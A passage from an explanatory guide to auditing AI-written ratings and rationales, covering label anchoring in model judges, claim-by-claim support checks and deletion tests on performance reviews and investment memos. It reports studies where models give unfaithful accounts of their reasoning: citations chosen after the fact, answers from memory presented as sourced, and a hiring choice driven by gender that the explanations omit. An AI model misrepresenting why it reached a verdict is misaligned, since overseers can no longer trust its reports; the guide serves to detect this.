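| Plain judge | 46–55% | 75–100% | 75–100% | 23–100% |
| Rubric judge | 10–21% | 66–92% | 65–90% | 13–88% |
| Evidence lock | 3–9% | 4–9% | 4–9% | 4–10% |

With true labels, outcome anchoring was 1.00 for every plain judge, 0.91 to 1.00 for the rubric judges and 0.00 to 0.77 under the lock. Because the measure is a share of the movement in verdicts, it can be high when they have barely moved. The 0.77 came from Qwen2.5-7B, whose verdicts moved by 1.0 percentage point towards the favoured summary and 0.3 points towards the other. The raw shifts, which are more informative, were 29 to 49 points for the plain judges, 55 to 71 for the rubric judges and at most 1 under the lock.

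The results with flipped labels are harder to explain. The judges chose summary 1 about as often as before, but their choices should have reversed if they had been favouring whichever summary was labelled as a language model's. Tapwal and colleagues describe the plain judges' result as negligible anchoring in one place and strong anchoring in another, and some of their calculated shifts don't match their own counts. The labels clearly affected the verdicts, but the judges may not have been responding to their meaning.

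After the true labels replaced the flipped ones, the plain and rubric judges changed 75% to 85% of their verdicts, compared with 5% to 22% under the lock. No condition repeated the question with the same labels, so some of these changes may have been a reaction to being asked again. As a plain judge, Mistral-7B chose summary 1 every time under both sets of labels, yet changed 76% of its verdicts when one set replaced the other.

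The evidence on rationale anchoring is weaker. When the verdict stayed the same, about 43% of Mistral's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama's leaned towards the label, compared with 10% or less for the other three models. Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations drifted by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is hard to believe, because by their formula it would make two explanations of the same verdict less similar than two unrelated texts.

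### Why a rubric alone did worst

Tapwal and colleagues also padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it in a more confident tone, without changing its facts. Given the usual advice to use a rubric, the results are awkward:

| | Shift towards padded summary | Shift towards confident summary | Explanations that echoed the padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 4–11 points | 4–11 points | 30–55% |
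| Rubric judge | 9–14 points | 8–14 points | 48–70% |
| Evidence lock | 0–2 points | 0–2 points | 15–26% |

Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency reward an assertive tone. Judges could similarly mistake padding for completeness, although the conciseness criterion should have counted against it. Another possible reason is that the rubric judges called 71% to 84% of the blind pairs ties, which a small cue may be enough to break.

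The rubric prompt, as printed, names the four criteria but does not define levels, set weights or specify what counts as evidence. The experiment therefore shows the danger of rating against a list of headings, which is what many review forms contain, and is weaker evidence about rubrics with defined levels. A confident self-review is likely to do well on a form that has a heading for "strategic thinking" and nothing underneath it.

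Asking for an explanation is not a safeguard either. Tan and colleagues had 18 models assess résumés with and without asking them to write a two- or three-sentence explanation before the verdict. In head-to-head comparisons, the average gap in win rates between the best- and worst-treated groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points with explanations. When the models scored résumés separately, the gap in how often a group received the top score rose from 6.3 to 7.2 points.

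Tan and colleagues conclude only that asking for explanations "may amplify bias". The average rose on all four of their measures, but none of the tests for a consistent direction across models was significant. In the most lopsided result, 12 of the 18 models got worse, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Karvonen and Marks found the opposite in one setting.

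### What the lock can lose

The lock's good results came with many ties. Judges using it called ties on 82% to 94% of the blind pairs, and labels barely changed that. Ties were usually right for these summaries, but when a judge calls nearly everything a tie, labels have few verdicts to change. The study does not show whether judges using the lock would notice a real difference. It also reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs. Finally, a summary is much easier to compare with its source than a review is with Dana's year.

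Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, tested stronger judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, on 1,500 pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. Asking for evidence and a verdict in the same request made little difference to how often the judges agreed with people (76.0% and 75.6%, against 75.3% and 75.8% without the evidence). When the judges instead gave the verdict in a second request that contained only their locked notes, agreement fell to 71.7% and 70.0%. Their verdicts also became 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to change when the order of the answers was swapped. The notes had probably left out distinctions that mattered, and the judges could not go back to the answers to find them.

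Singh did not test labels, so the experiment does not contradict the finding that a lock protects against them. The two locks may also have differed. Tapwal and colleagues describe separate turns, but their published prompt combines the notes, scores and verdict in one request, with both summaries in view. If they ran it that way, their lock was closer to Singh's single-request version, which did no harm.

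Singh advises using the notes to assist the decision without replacing the source. For Dana, that means putting the frozen notes next to the rating question and keeping the cleaned record open. If the rater finds something missing from the notes, she adds it with a date, so an auditor can see that it was added later. Neither study tested this compromise against labels, and any cue left in the record could still affect the rating. I would worry more about a rater who can't check whether Dana led the migration, because a mistake about that could change the rating by itself.

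### Notes chosen to fit a verdict

A note-taker who already thinks Dana deserves a 4 can pick quotations that support that rating, and freezing the notes then makes a biased selection look official. The date on the file shows that the notes came before the recorded rating, but not that they came before anyone had formed an opinion.

Such selection is easier to see when a second person takes notes from the same record without seeing the first set or knowing what rating anyone expects. The two note-takers can then discuss the passages that only one of them picked out, and a third person can settle any remaining disagreements. Philipp and colleagues used a similar arrangement for most of their questions, with two physicians marking independently and another adding ratings where there was no majority. Even these experts differed, with agreement on correctness averaging 0.61 out of a possible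 1, so a mismatch between two sets of notes does not prove bias. Running the same model twice is a weaker check, because both runs may favour the same kind of passage.

The form can also require a search for contrary evidence. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), eleven models tried to find a hidden rule about three-number sequences by proposing sequences and learning whether they fitted. The models often proposed sequences that would confirm their current guess. Telling them to consider counterexamples, or giving them similar instructions, raised their average success rate from 42% to 56%.

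A model that finds contrary evidence may still weigh it poorly. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports an exploratory test that instructed search-equipped models to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis. Accuracy rose by 23 percentage points for a Qwen model and 30 for a GLM model, but fell by 10.5 points for a MiniMax model, even though that model opened contrary sources more often.

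The notes on Norvale should therefore include the strongest passage against buying, such as a footnote about its debt, and the analyst should explain why it did or did not change her view. If the search finds no such passage, the notes should list the documents searched, since finding no bad news in a company's press releases means much less than finding none in its accounts.

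## Checking each claim against the record

Even prose written from frozen notes can overstate them, so someone has to check the finished rationale against the record, one claim at a time:

1. Split the rationale into single claims.
2. Find the passage in the record that bears on each claim.
3. Mark the claim as supported, overstated, absent from the record or contradicted.
4. Search the record for important evidence that the rationale leaves out.

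### Splitting, finding and marking

A sentence often contains several claims, and the link between them can be a claim too. *FECT* (2025), on AI summaries of customer calls, splits "Customer was annoyed about slow delivery" into four parts: there was a delivery, it was slow, the customer was annoyed, and the slow delivery was the cause. "Dana's testing cut billing complaints" can be split the same way. The record might show that Dana did the testing and that billing complaints fell, without showing that the testing caused the fall.

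Software extracts claims from longer text fairly well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from longer answers. One claim misstated the original, and another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

Choosing a quote that supports a claim is harder than copying one accurately. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 invented questions from clinical guidelines and back every claim with a word-for-word quote. Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine quote for 98.0% of its claims, but a model judge found that the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, the figure rose to 85.1%. Most of the missing evidence was in the source, but the model had quoted too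 little of it. A checker should therefore search the whole record before marking a claim as unsupported.

A claim is *supported* if the record confirms every part of it, and *overstated* if the record confirms only a weaker version. It is *absent* if nothing in the record shows whether it is true. An absent claim may still be true, but the reader of the review has no way to know. A claim is *contradicted* only if a passage about the same person, project and period conflicts with it.

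People disagree about such labels. In *COACH meets QUORUM* (2026), two developers checked claims that a health-advice system had made about its users' data. Their agreement was moderate (0.58, where 1 is perfect), and they disagreed most about claims that one of them considered faulty. When a review affects someone's pay, two people should label the claims separately and then compare their labels.

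The marks give a simple summary figure:

support rate = supported claims ÷ all claims checked

This follows an earlier measure called FActScore, which splits a long answer into small facts and calculates the percentage that a reliable source supports. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies.

### A worked performance review

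Suppose Dana's file now holds more documents and her manager has a longer draft. Everything in this example is invented.

> Dana exceeded expectations this year. She led the billing migration, which went live two weeks early. She wrote the test plan, ran all four rounds of testing and trained 12 people in finance to use the new system. Her work cut billing complaints. She is consistently calm under pressure and is a natural mentor to new colleagues. In August she covered for the release manager for two weeks. Senior stakeholders value her judgement. Rating: exceeds expectations.

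The first and last sentences state the rating. The rest contains ten claims.

| Claim | What the record contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| She led the billing migration | The project plan names Omar Haddad as lead and Dana as head of testing | Contradicted |
| It went live two weeks early | Steering minutes from May | Supported |
| She wrote the test plan | The plan, with Dana as its author | Supported |
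| She ran all four rounds of testing | Four test logs with her signature | Supported |
| She trained 12 people in finance | An attendance list with 12 names | Supported |
| Her work cut billing complaints | No figures on complaints | Absent |
| She is consistently calm under pressure | One email about the week of the launch | Overstated |
| She is a natural mentor | One new colleague's thanks for an afternoon's help | Overstated |
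| She covered for the release manager | The August rota | Supported |
| Senior stakeholders value her judgement | Nothing from any senior stakeholder | Absent |

The support rate is 5 ÷ 10, or 50%. A stricter checker might split the claim about complaints in two (complaints fell, and her work was the reason), which would lower the rate to 5 ÷ 11, or 45%. Anyone comparing rates between reviews should therefore split the claims in every review by the same rule.

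The table starts from the review, so it can't reveal what the review omits. To find omissions, the checker reads the whole record and looks at every evidence note the review did not use. In the June email, finance reported three errors after the launch and complained that Dana's handover guide, due on 30 May, arrived on 20 June. The errors may not have been Dana's fault, but the missed deadline was, and the review mentions neither.

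With the failed claims struck out and the missed deadline added, the review reads:

> The billing migration went live two weeks early. Dana wrote the test plan, ran all four rounds of testing and trained 12 people in finance to use the new system. In August she covered for the release manager for two weeks. Her handover guide reached finance three weeks late.

The manager could restore the two overstated claims in a weaker, accurate form, such as "one colleague praised her calmness during the launch", but they would add little.

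The claims that made Dana sound exceptional failed the check, and the remaining text describes competent work on a project that finished early. If the form uses the levels suggested earlier, that fits "meets". "Exceeds expectations" requires her to have finished on time and solved a problem that would have delayed a project. Nothing in the remaining text shows that she solved such a problem, so the same text could appear under either rating.

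This doesn't prove that Dana deserves the lower rating. One of her tests may have caught a fault that would have stopped the launch, and the manager can check the logs or ask Omar. If the manager finds such a fault, she should add it to the record with a date. Otherwise, she has to reconsider the rating as well as the wording. The corrected text now has a support rate of 100%, but the "exceeds expectations" rating could still be unjustified.

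The support rate also weights every claim equally. Adding five true but trivial claims about meetings Dana attended would raise the original draft's rate from 50% to 67%. A checker should therefore report any contradictions separately, and say whether the record supports each claim needed for the rating.

### Claims that no record can settle

Suppose the draft had included the claim that Dana "lacks executive presence". No document could confirm or refute this, because it doesn't describe anything she did or failed to do.

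Fact-checking studies usually exclude opinions. *HalluPeer* (2026), which looks for false statements in reviews of scientific papers, instructs its checker to ignore opinions, such as whether a paper is novel. This makes sense for counting factual errors. In a performance review, however, an opinion may have decided the rating, and a high support rate would then be falsely reassuring.

The reviewer should ask the manager for a specific occasion, including what Dana did, who saw it, what happened as a result, and which criterion on the form it concerns. The manager might answer, "At the budget meeting on 9 September, the finance director asked Dana twice what a delay would cost. She had no figure, and the decision moved to October." The reviewer can check each part of this against the minutes, and Dana can respond to it. The answer may also suggest that her problem was preparation, which calls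 for different advice.

One meeting doesn't establish a pattern, so the manager should look for others, including any that went well. She should also ask whether she would have marked down another employee for the same thing. If she can't name an occasion that supports the claim, she should remove the sentence from the review and give the opinion no weight in the rating.

Some criticisms don't need a quoted passage. *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation* (2026) exempts comments that something is missing, such as a complaint that a paper lacks human evaluation. "There is no feedback from clients in Dana's file" is a similar claim, but someone still has to search the file to check it.

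### Wording that signals overreach

Certain kinds of wording make a claim much harder to support, and a checker who is short of time can start with them.

| Wording | Example | What the record would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Causal verbs | "Her work cut complaints" | Complaints fell afterwards, and other changes don't explain the fall |
| Superlatives | "The strongest tester on the team" | The same evidence for every tester |
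| "Consistently", "always" | "Consistently calm under pressure" | Several dated occasions, and a search for exceptions |
| Forecasts without a range | "Sales will grow by 8% next year" | The assumptions behind the forecast, with a low and a high estimate |

These words only show where to look. "All four rounds of testing" sounds sweeping but is true, and the worst error in Dana's review came from the plain verb "led."

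### An investment memo

The case for buying Norvale needs the same treatment, with closer attention to figures, dates and sources.

| Claim | What to check |
|---|---|
| The operating margin has widened for three quarters running | The margin for each quarter, calculated on the same accounting basis |
| It widened because the service business grew | Margins by division, and other possible causes such as lower steel prices |
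| Management has paid sensible prices for acquisitions | An opinion: ask what Norvale paid and what the businesses have earned since |
| The order book covers most of next year's expected sales | The date of the order book, the source of the sales forecast, and customers' rights to cancel |
| The shares are cheap at 14 times expected earnings | The date of the share price, the source of the earnings forecast, and the choice of comparison companies |

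Old data can change the conclusion. Suppose the figure of 14 uses a share price from March, and the price has since risen by a quarter while the earnings forecast has stayed the same. The shares now cost 17.5 times expected earnings and may no longer be cheap.

Even when an AI system gets few claims wrong, many of its memos can contain a mistake. For *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI systems write 1,440 memos about 30 real companies, using only official documents such as filings and earnings releases. Their software extracted 77,272 claims and checked them against the same documents. Depending on the system, the documents contradicted only 1.2% to 1.8% of the claims, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

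The arithmetic is simple. If each of n claims has the same independent chance p of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Claude's memos averaged about 50 claims, with an error rate of 1.28%. At that rate, the formula gives a 47% chance that a memo contains at least one error, and 41% of the memos did. Codex's memos averaged 63 claims, with an error rate of 1.77%. The formula gives 68% for these, but only 37% contained an error. This gap is large because Codex's errors clustered, with about three in each affected memo. A checker who finds one error should therefore read the rest of that memo more closely.

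An investment practitioner who read some of the memos found four common kinds of error: events from after the reporting period, figures with the wrong size or sign, figures taken from the wrong row of the right table, and confusion between two concepts, such as operating cash flow and free cash flow. Claims about later events are easy to miss because no sentence in the documents contradicts them.

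False claims that something was missing were also common. Codex wrote 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure when it had. Its memo on Home Depot, for example, lists comparable sales growth as "not disclosed", although the earnings release gives an increase of 0.8%.

Readers can spot some errors without opening a source. The Home Depot memo gives total quarterly sales of $39.7 billion, then lists building materials alone at $52.8 billion, presumably a figure for the full year. It also reports that decor sales fell by 0.3%, but a few lines later it reports that nothing on its list declined.

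People reviewed 200 of the claims that the software had marked as contradicted and agreed with 94% of those marks. It is harder to judge how often the software wrongly marked claims as "verified", because the paper has unfilled placeholders where those results should be. The true share of memos with an error could therefore be higher.

### What a correct citation shows

A source can support a claim even if the model didn't use that source to write it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the source also helped to produce the claim. A model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany can write this from memory and then cite any source that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, and the finished text looks the same as it would if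 the model had used the source.

To look for it, they had Command R+, a model built to cite its sources, answer questions from a handful of documents. They then copied a few words of each answer into a document the model had not cited for those words, and asked again. The model cited the altered document in 57% of cases when that document was relevant to the question and in 12% when it was a random one.

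Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found a weaker effect. The model moved its citation to the altered passage in 9% to 15% of cases on questions drawn from Wikipedia, and in 3% on questions drawn from other web pages. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger to show that he played the Joker. After the researchers added four words of its answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it cited that summary instead. They acknowledge that this may not be post-rationalization, since a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite one that contains those words.

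In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used a more direct test. They changed a fact, such as a date, everywhere in the passages and asked the question again. A model that relied on the passages should have given the changed fact. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers the researchers could classify gave the original fact from memory. The rate depended partly on how implausible the change was. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when a date was changed by two to five years and 16.3% when it was changed by more than a century. The four larger models attached citations to at least 89% of the answers they gave from memory.

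Abbas and colleagues also tried software that judges whether a passage supports a claim, and it was no better than chance at identifying answers the model had given from memory. They argue that checks of support can't detect the problem, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because they had removed the original date from every passage. The cited passage therefore disagreed with the answer, and a person comparing the two dates would have noticed. This is a good reason to compare figures and dates directly. When the model's memory agrees with the source, though, the comparison can't show which one the model used.

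A model is unlikely to have learned anything about Dana in training, but it may repeat her manager's opening remark and cite the minutes for it. For a large listed company, it may have learned an old set of accounts. Verdicts have the same problem. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) points out that a model can name a real and accurate legal authority on which its verdict does not depend. To find out what produced a rating, someone has to change the evidence and see whether the rating changes.

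### What automatic checkers can and can't do

Two checkers can give very different results for the same text. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) tested 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. MiniCheck, a specialised checking program, found no support for 28.8% of them, while a general-purpose model found none for 11.0%. Both flagged the same 8.7% as unsupported, and both found the highest share of unsupported claims in finance. Because the two percentages differ so much, they are poor estimates of the true rate, but the claims that both checkers flag are a good place to start a review.

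A checker may also use the wrong standard. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), five models wrote one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the interpretations, and trained people scored a sample of 60.

The judge penalised a sound inference and rewarded a weak one that shared the topic of the original remark. When one interviewer said "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", a model described her as astonished. People gave this description an average of 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it the equivalent of 2 for faithfulness to the source because it introduced information that the speaker had not stated. Another remark was little more than "for math teacher. Yeah, okay". A model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator.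 The judge gave this a 5, while people gave it 2.22.

Han and colleagues picked these examples because the disagreement was large, and the judge is an old model, so the examples don't show how often a current one would fail. But in a performance review, a judge that made the same errors could reject a manager's fair conclusion that a customer was frustrated, and accept a grand claim about Dana's experience because her file mentions the same subject.

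Software that picks out the evidence behind a decision can fail in a different way, by choosing text that seems to have driven the decision but doesn't justify it. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They then used two methods to extract the text that seemed to drive each prediction. The better method scored 0.61 and 0.78 on two measures of faithfulness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for randomly chosen text. But a legal expert who read its extracts for ten cases decided that in seven cases they neither supported a violation nor gave enough information to find one. The expert reached the same conclusion in nine out of ten cases for the other method.

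The expert objected partly because many extracts were meaningless fragments, such as "stated that, based". A fluent review has the opposite problem, so the comparison is limited, and ten cases is a small sample. Still, the study shows that text can influence a model without being a reason a person would accept. Three model judges were poor substitutes for the expert. The highest agreement between a model judge and the expert was 0.40, with a plausible range from 0.05 to 0.71.

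Asking a model judge which of two rationales is better is risky, because the answer may depend on how convincing they sound. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025), plausibility was among the best predictors of which answers people preferred, along with correctness and completeness. Most of the questions were about mathematics and logic, where correctness is easier to judge than in a review. Li and colleagues recommend using several model judges, because different models gave different results.

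Repeating the check with the same judge is less useful, because a judge can be just as consistent when it is wrong. In *The Stability Trap* (2026), model judges assessed machine-written career statements on qualities such as empathy and motivational tone, and on six of seven questions they gave the same answer every time.

Ordinary software is best for exact checks, such as whether a quote appears in its source, whether a figure and its date match, and whether totals add up. A language model can split the text, find candidate passages and suggest marks for plain factual claims. A person should then read every claim the model did not mark as supported, and a sample of those it did.

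A person needs to check claims about causes, character and prospects from the start, and to look for important omissions. Software can confirm that Dana's attendance list has 12 names, but someone who knows the job needs to judge whether a late handover guide outweighs an early launch.

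## Testing whether the stated reasons moved the rating

To find out whether a cited fact affected the rating, someone has to change that fact in the original record and ask for the rating again, using the same model version and prompt. This works only if a model produced the rating. If a manager chose the rating herself, rerunning the model won't reveal her reasons.

### Deletion tests and the noise floor

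A deletion test replaces one piece of evidence with neutral text of about the same length and measures how far the rating moves:

effect = rating with the evidence − average rating with neutral replacements

Suppose a credit memo cites a covenant, a promise to a lender such as keeping debt below four times earnings. The neutral text that replaces it might describe the company's office lease. *Reading Is Not Using* (Liu and Liu, 2026) used five replacements for each fact, because any single replacement paragraph can shift a model's answer in its own way. The checker should also remove the fact wherever else it appears in the file, or the model can still use it.

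An effect of 0.4 points means little by itself, because an irrelevant edit might move the rating just as far. To measure how far irrelevant edits move the rating (the noise floor), the checker replaces the evidence with one irrelevant paragraph at a time and compares each result with the same average. Ten paragraphs are a reasonable number, and the largest change serves as a simple noise floor. Since the same prompt can give different answers, the checker should run each version of the file several times and compare the averages.

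The irrelevant paragraphs have to go in the same place as the evidence, because irrelevant edits elsewhere in the file can make the noise floor look too low. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) gave small open models quiz questions with several possible answers, each with a short profile. The model chose one answer and said what was missing from the profile of another, such as a film director's date of death. Rastogi then added either the missing fact or an irrelevant sentence to that profile and asked again. The missing fact changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence in one set of tests, but not reliably in the other two. The strongest result was that the same irrelevant sentence attracted more choices when added to the option the model had criticised than when added to one it hadn't mentioned.

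Rastogi's design can also test complaints that something is missing. If Dana loses points in her review for having no client feedback, her manager can add an invented client email to a copy of the file and see whether the score rises. The manager should first check the original file for client feedback, because about 32% of the specific complaints in Rastogi's pilot were about facts that the profile already contained.

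Even with ten irrelevant edits, some facts may seem to matter by chance. If editing a fact with no influence affects the rating in the same way as an irrelevant edit, that fact has a 1 in 11 chance of moving the rating further than all ten. For m such facts and k irrelevant edits, the chance of at least one false alarm is m ÷ (m + k). With ten irrelevant edits, that is 3 in 13 for three facts and 2 in 3 for twenty. A checker should mark an effect only slightly above the noise floor as unclear, then test it again with more edits. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of models' behaviour, leaves a similar gap between true and false. It labels a claimed cause true if changing the prompt moves the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it moves it by at most 15.

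Whole-number scores can hide an effect, because a fact can make a 4 less likely without changing the most common score. For Dana's review, it would be better to compare the average score over 20 runs with and without the fact.

### Reversing a fact and swapping one the rationale leaves out

A reversal replaces a fact with its opposite, so a company close to breaching its covenant now has plenty of room. This tests whether the model responds to the paragraph's content or just to its subject. If the stated risk stays high after the reversal but falls when the paragraph is removed, the model may be responding mostly to the word "covenant".

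Reversals also tend to produce larger effects than deletions. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had models choose financial advisers for invented clients, score the risk of invented prompts, and name the three factors that had most influenced each answer. In a comparison on two Claude models, replacing the top-ranked factor with a very different value changed the answer 62% of the time, while removing it did so 53% of the time. Replacing a factor with a similar value had less effect.

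The checker can also swap a fact that the rationale does not mention. This works like the label swaps and planted hints described earlier, except that the fact was already in the file. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, now an old model, to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and nothing else, it still chose the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70% of the time. Its explanations never mentioned gender. One praised the younger candidate's problem-solving skills before the swap, and another praised the older candidate's experience after it.

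### A worked investment memo

The company and figures in this example are invented. A fund is considering a loan to Ostrey Freight, and a model has written this assessment:

> Ostrey Freight has a 9.0% chance of defaulting within 12 months. Its debt is close to the limit in its loan covenant, and one customer provides 45% of its revenue.

The file also names the university that Ostrey's founder attended, which the memo does not mention. The analyst tests all three facts, using five replacements for each. To measure the noise floor, she also puts ten irrelevant paragraphs in the same places, one at a time, and compares each result with the average for the fact that the paragraph replaced. Including the original, this makes 26 versions of the file. She runs each version five times, 130 requests in total, and averages the results.

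| Edit | Stated default risk | Largest or average movement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | |
| Covenant paragraph replaced | 5.2% | 3.8 points |
| Customer concentration replaced | 8.8% | 0.2 points |
| Founder's university swapped | 7.1% | 1.9 points |
| Irrelevant paragraph in a fact's place | Within 0.6 points of the figure above for that fact | 0.6 points |

The covenant's effect is more than six times the noise floor, so the analyst can say that it raised the model's estimate. She can't say that being close to the limit deserves 3.8 points, because the test measures how much the fact changed the model's estimate, not how much a good analyst would have changed it. She also can't treat the 3.8 points as the covenant's share of the 9.0, because the effects of separate edits may not sum to the total.

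The customer concentration had no detectable effect on the estimate. The memo presents it as a reason for the 9.0% figure, but the analyst should not repeat that to the fund's credit committee. The model may still have underweighted a serious risk to the lender. It might also have used the concentration if the covenant had not already pushed the estimate up.

Changing the founder's university moved the estimate by more than three times the noise floor, so the memo leaves out something that affected the estimate. One swap doesn't show why, though the model may associate the university with a region, a social class or a network of investors. The result could also differ for another company. The analyst could investigate by trying the same swap in other files, but she doesn't need to know the cause before acting. She should remove the university from the file, ask for a new estimate and write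 the memo from that.

### Facts that get lost in a long file

A cited fact can also fail a deletion test because there is too much text around it. Liu and Liu wrote a risk disclosure for each of twelve US companies, such as a covenant the company was close to breaching or the cost of settling a lawsuit, and inserted it into a condensed version of the company's annual report. They then lengthened the file from 2,000 tokens to 128,000, about the size of a full annual report. The added accounting and legal text was unrelated to the company, so it gave the model no new reason to discount the risk.

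Liu and Liu's main model was Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model with 9 billion parameters. They asked it to choose between buying, holding and selling, and read the probability of "sell" directly from its output. Commercial models don't provide those probabilities, so they asked qwen3.8-max, a commercial model, to estimate the company's chance of defaulting within 12 months. The table shows the disclosure's effect in percentage points.

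| Model and judgement | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base, probability of "sell" | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, probability of "sell" | 10.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| qwen3.8-max, stated default risk | 6.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

At 32,000 tokens and above, the disclosure changed the 9B model's rating no more than an irrelevant paragraph did. But when Liu and Liu asked the model in a separate request what the filing said about the risk, it gave the right facts for all twelve companies at every length. Asking the system questions about the filing would therefore not have revealed the problem.

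The larger models kept more of the effect. The commercial model's retrieval score barely changed with length (0.72 to 0.77 out of 1), and the disclosure's effect on its default estimates was clearly above the noise floor at 2,000 and 8,000 tokens but not at 128,000. The drop in this effect from the shortest to the longest files was not statistically significant for this model, so its decline is less certain than the 9B model's.

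The severity of a risk also had less effect on the model's recommendation in long files. Liu and Liu wrote seven versions of each disclosure, from nearly harmless to close to default. In short files, the 9B model's probability of "sell" was 23 points higher for the most severe version than for the mildest, but in the longest files the gap was only 4 points. The model still ranked pairs of versions correctly 79% of the time, compared with 93% in short files. A model can rank a company's risks sensibly while barely adjusting its recommendation for any of them.

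Moving an important paragraph closer to the question is unlikely to help. In files of 8,000 tokens, the disclosure had the same effect whether it came 1,000 or 5,500 tokens before the question. When Liu and Liu kept the distance at 1,000 tokens but lengthened the file to 32,000, the effect fell by 0.8 points.

Liu and Liu also altered the 9B model's internal memory to see how the disclosure reached the decision. This model keeps a running summary of fixed size and can also look up earlier text. Replacing the summary with one from a file without the disclosure removed about two-thirds of the effect, even though the model could still look up the disclosure. In a separate experiment, blocking lookup of the disclosure removed 44% to 48% of the effect. These results fit the idea that extra text crowds facts out of the summary, but they did not test this directly.

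To see whether the problem extended to real disclosures, they took twenty annual reports published after the models' training and removed a risk disclosure from each. In excerpts of about 2,000 tokens, including the disclosure raised the 27B model's probability of "sell" by 3.7 points on average, although the plausible range (−0.3 to 7.9) just includes zero. For the sixteen disclosures that were clearly bad news, the rise was 4.2 points and the range excluded zero. In the complete filings the effect was 0.0 points, although the model retrieved the disclosure correctly in all twenty. Some of this decline could be reasonable, because other information in a full report might make the risk less important. That explanation doesn't apply to the experiment with unrelated text.

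The study is a very preliminary draft with only twelve companies in its main experiment. Its main model is a base model, one without the further training that makes a model useful as an assistant. In files of 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, bad news made the version with that training less likely to sell when the unrelated text came before the company's material, and more likely when it came after. Liu and Liu have no explanation for this odd result. An analyst should therefore test the system she uses, on files as long as the ones she gives it.

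### Getting the fact into the decision

Liu and Liu also tried several ways of restoring the disclosure's effect. The table shows the 9B model's results, again in points of "sell" probability.

| Workflow | 2,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Read the file and decide | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Summarise each section, then decide from the notes | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Repeat the paragraph word for word before the question | 0.2 | 1.3 |
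| Ask about the risk, then put the answer before the question | 12.6 | 8.5 |

Summarising failed even when the whole file fitted into one section. Liu and Liu read the notes for the shortest files and found that the disclosure was missing from all 24 sets. The notes had a strict length limit, and the model had filled them with revenue, expenses and other facts from the start of each section. A higher limit might have worked better, but anyone who summarises a long file before rating it should check that the notes include the important facts.

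Extended reasoning, tested on the commercial model, did not help either. At 2,000 tokens, it reduced the disclosure's effect on stated default risk from 6.1 points to about 2. At 128,000 tokens, the effect was 2.2 points at low effort and 0.2 points at the highest effort.

The successful workflow asked the model a specific question about the risk, including the amounts, and placed its answer just before the investment question, with the full file still available. A short answer written by the researchers worked about as well, but one from a weaker model helped much less. When Liu and Liu inserted a disclosure into twelve complete annual reports, the workflow raised the disclosure's effect from −0.4 points to 4.3.

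This supports the earlier advice to put the frozen evidence notes next to the rating question and keep the record open, but the disclosure may now have too much influence. Its effect was 8.5 points in the longest files, more than double the 3.2 points in a short file without help. In short files, the same workflow quadrupled the effect.

The experiment can't show which figure is right, because nobody established how much each disclosure should change an investor's view. The 27B model gave the disclosures 10.5 points in short files without any help, so 8.5 is not obviously absurd. The figure also depends on the layout, falling to 5.5 when the unrelated text came after the company's material. But the workflow includes a question about one piece of bad news and places the answer where it has the most influence, without doing the same for facts that might offset it. If an analyst asked only about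 Ostrey's covenant, she would probably get a higher default estimate than if she also asked about its cash reserves.

The analyst should therefore choose the questions before seeing the rating, and include good news as well as bad. For Ostrey, the questions might cover the covenant, customer concentration, cash and recent contracts. The answers should be of similar length, and she can reorder them to see whether the estimate changes. Whether the estimates are valid is a separate question.

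### Comparing the cited facts with the influential ones

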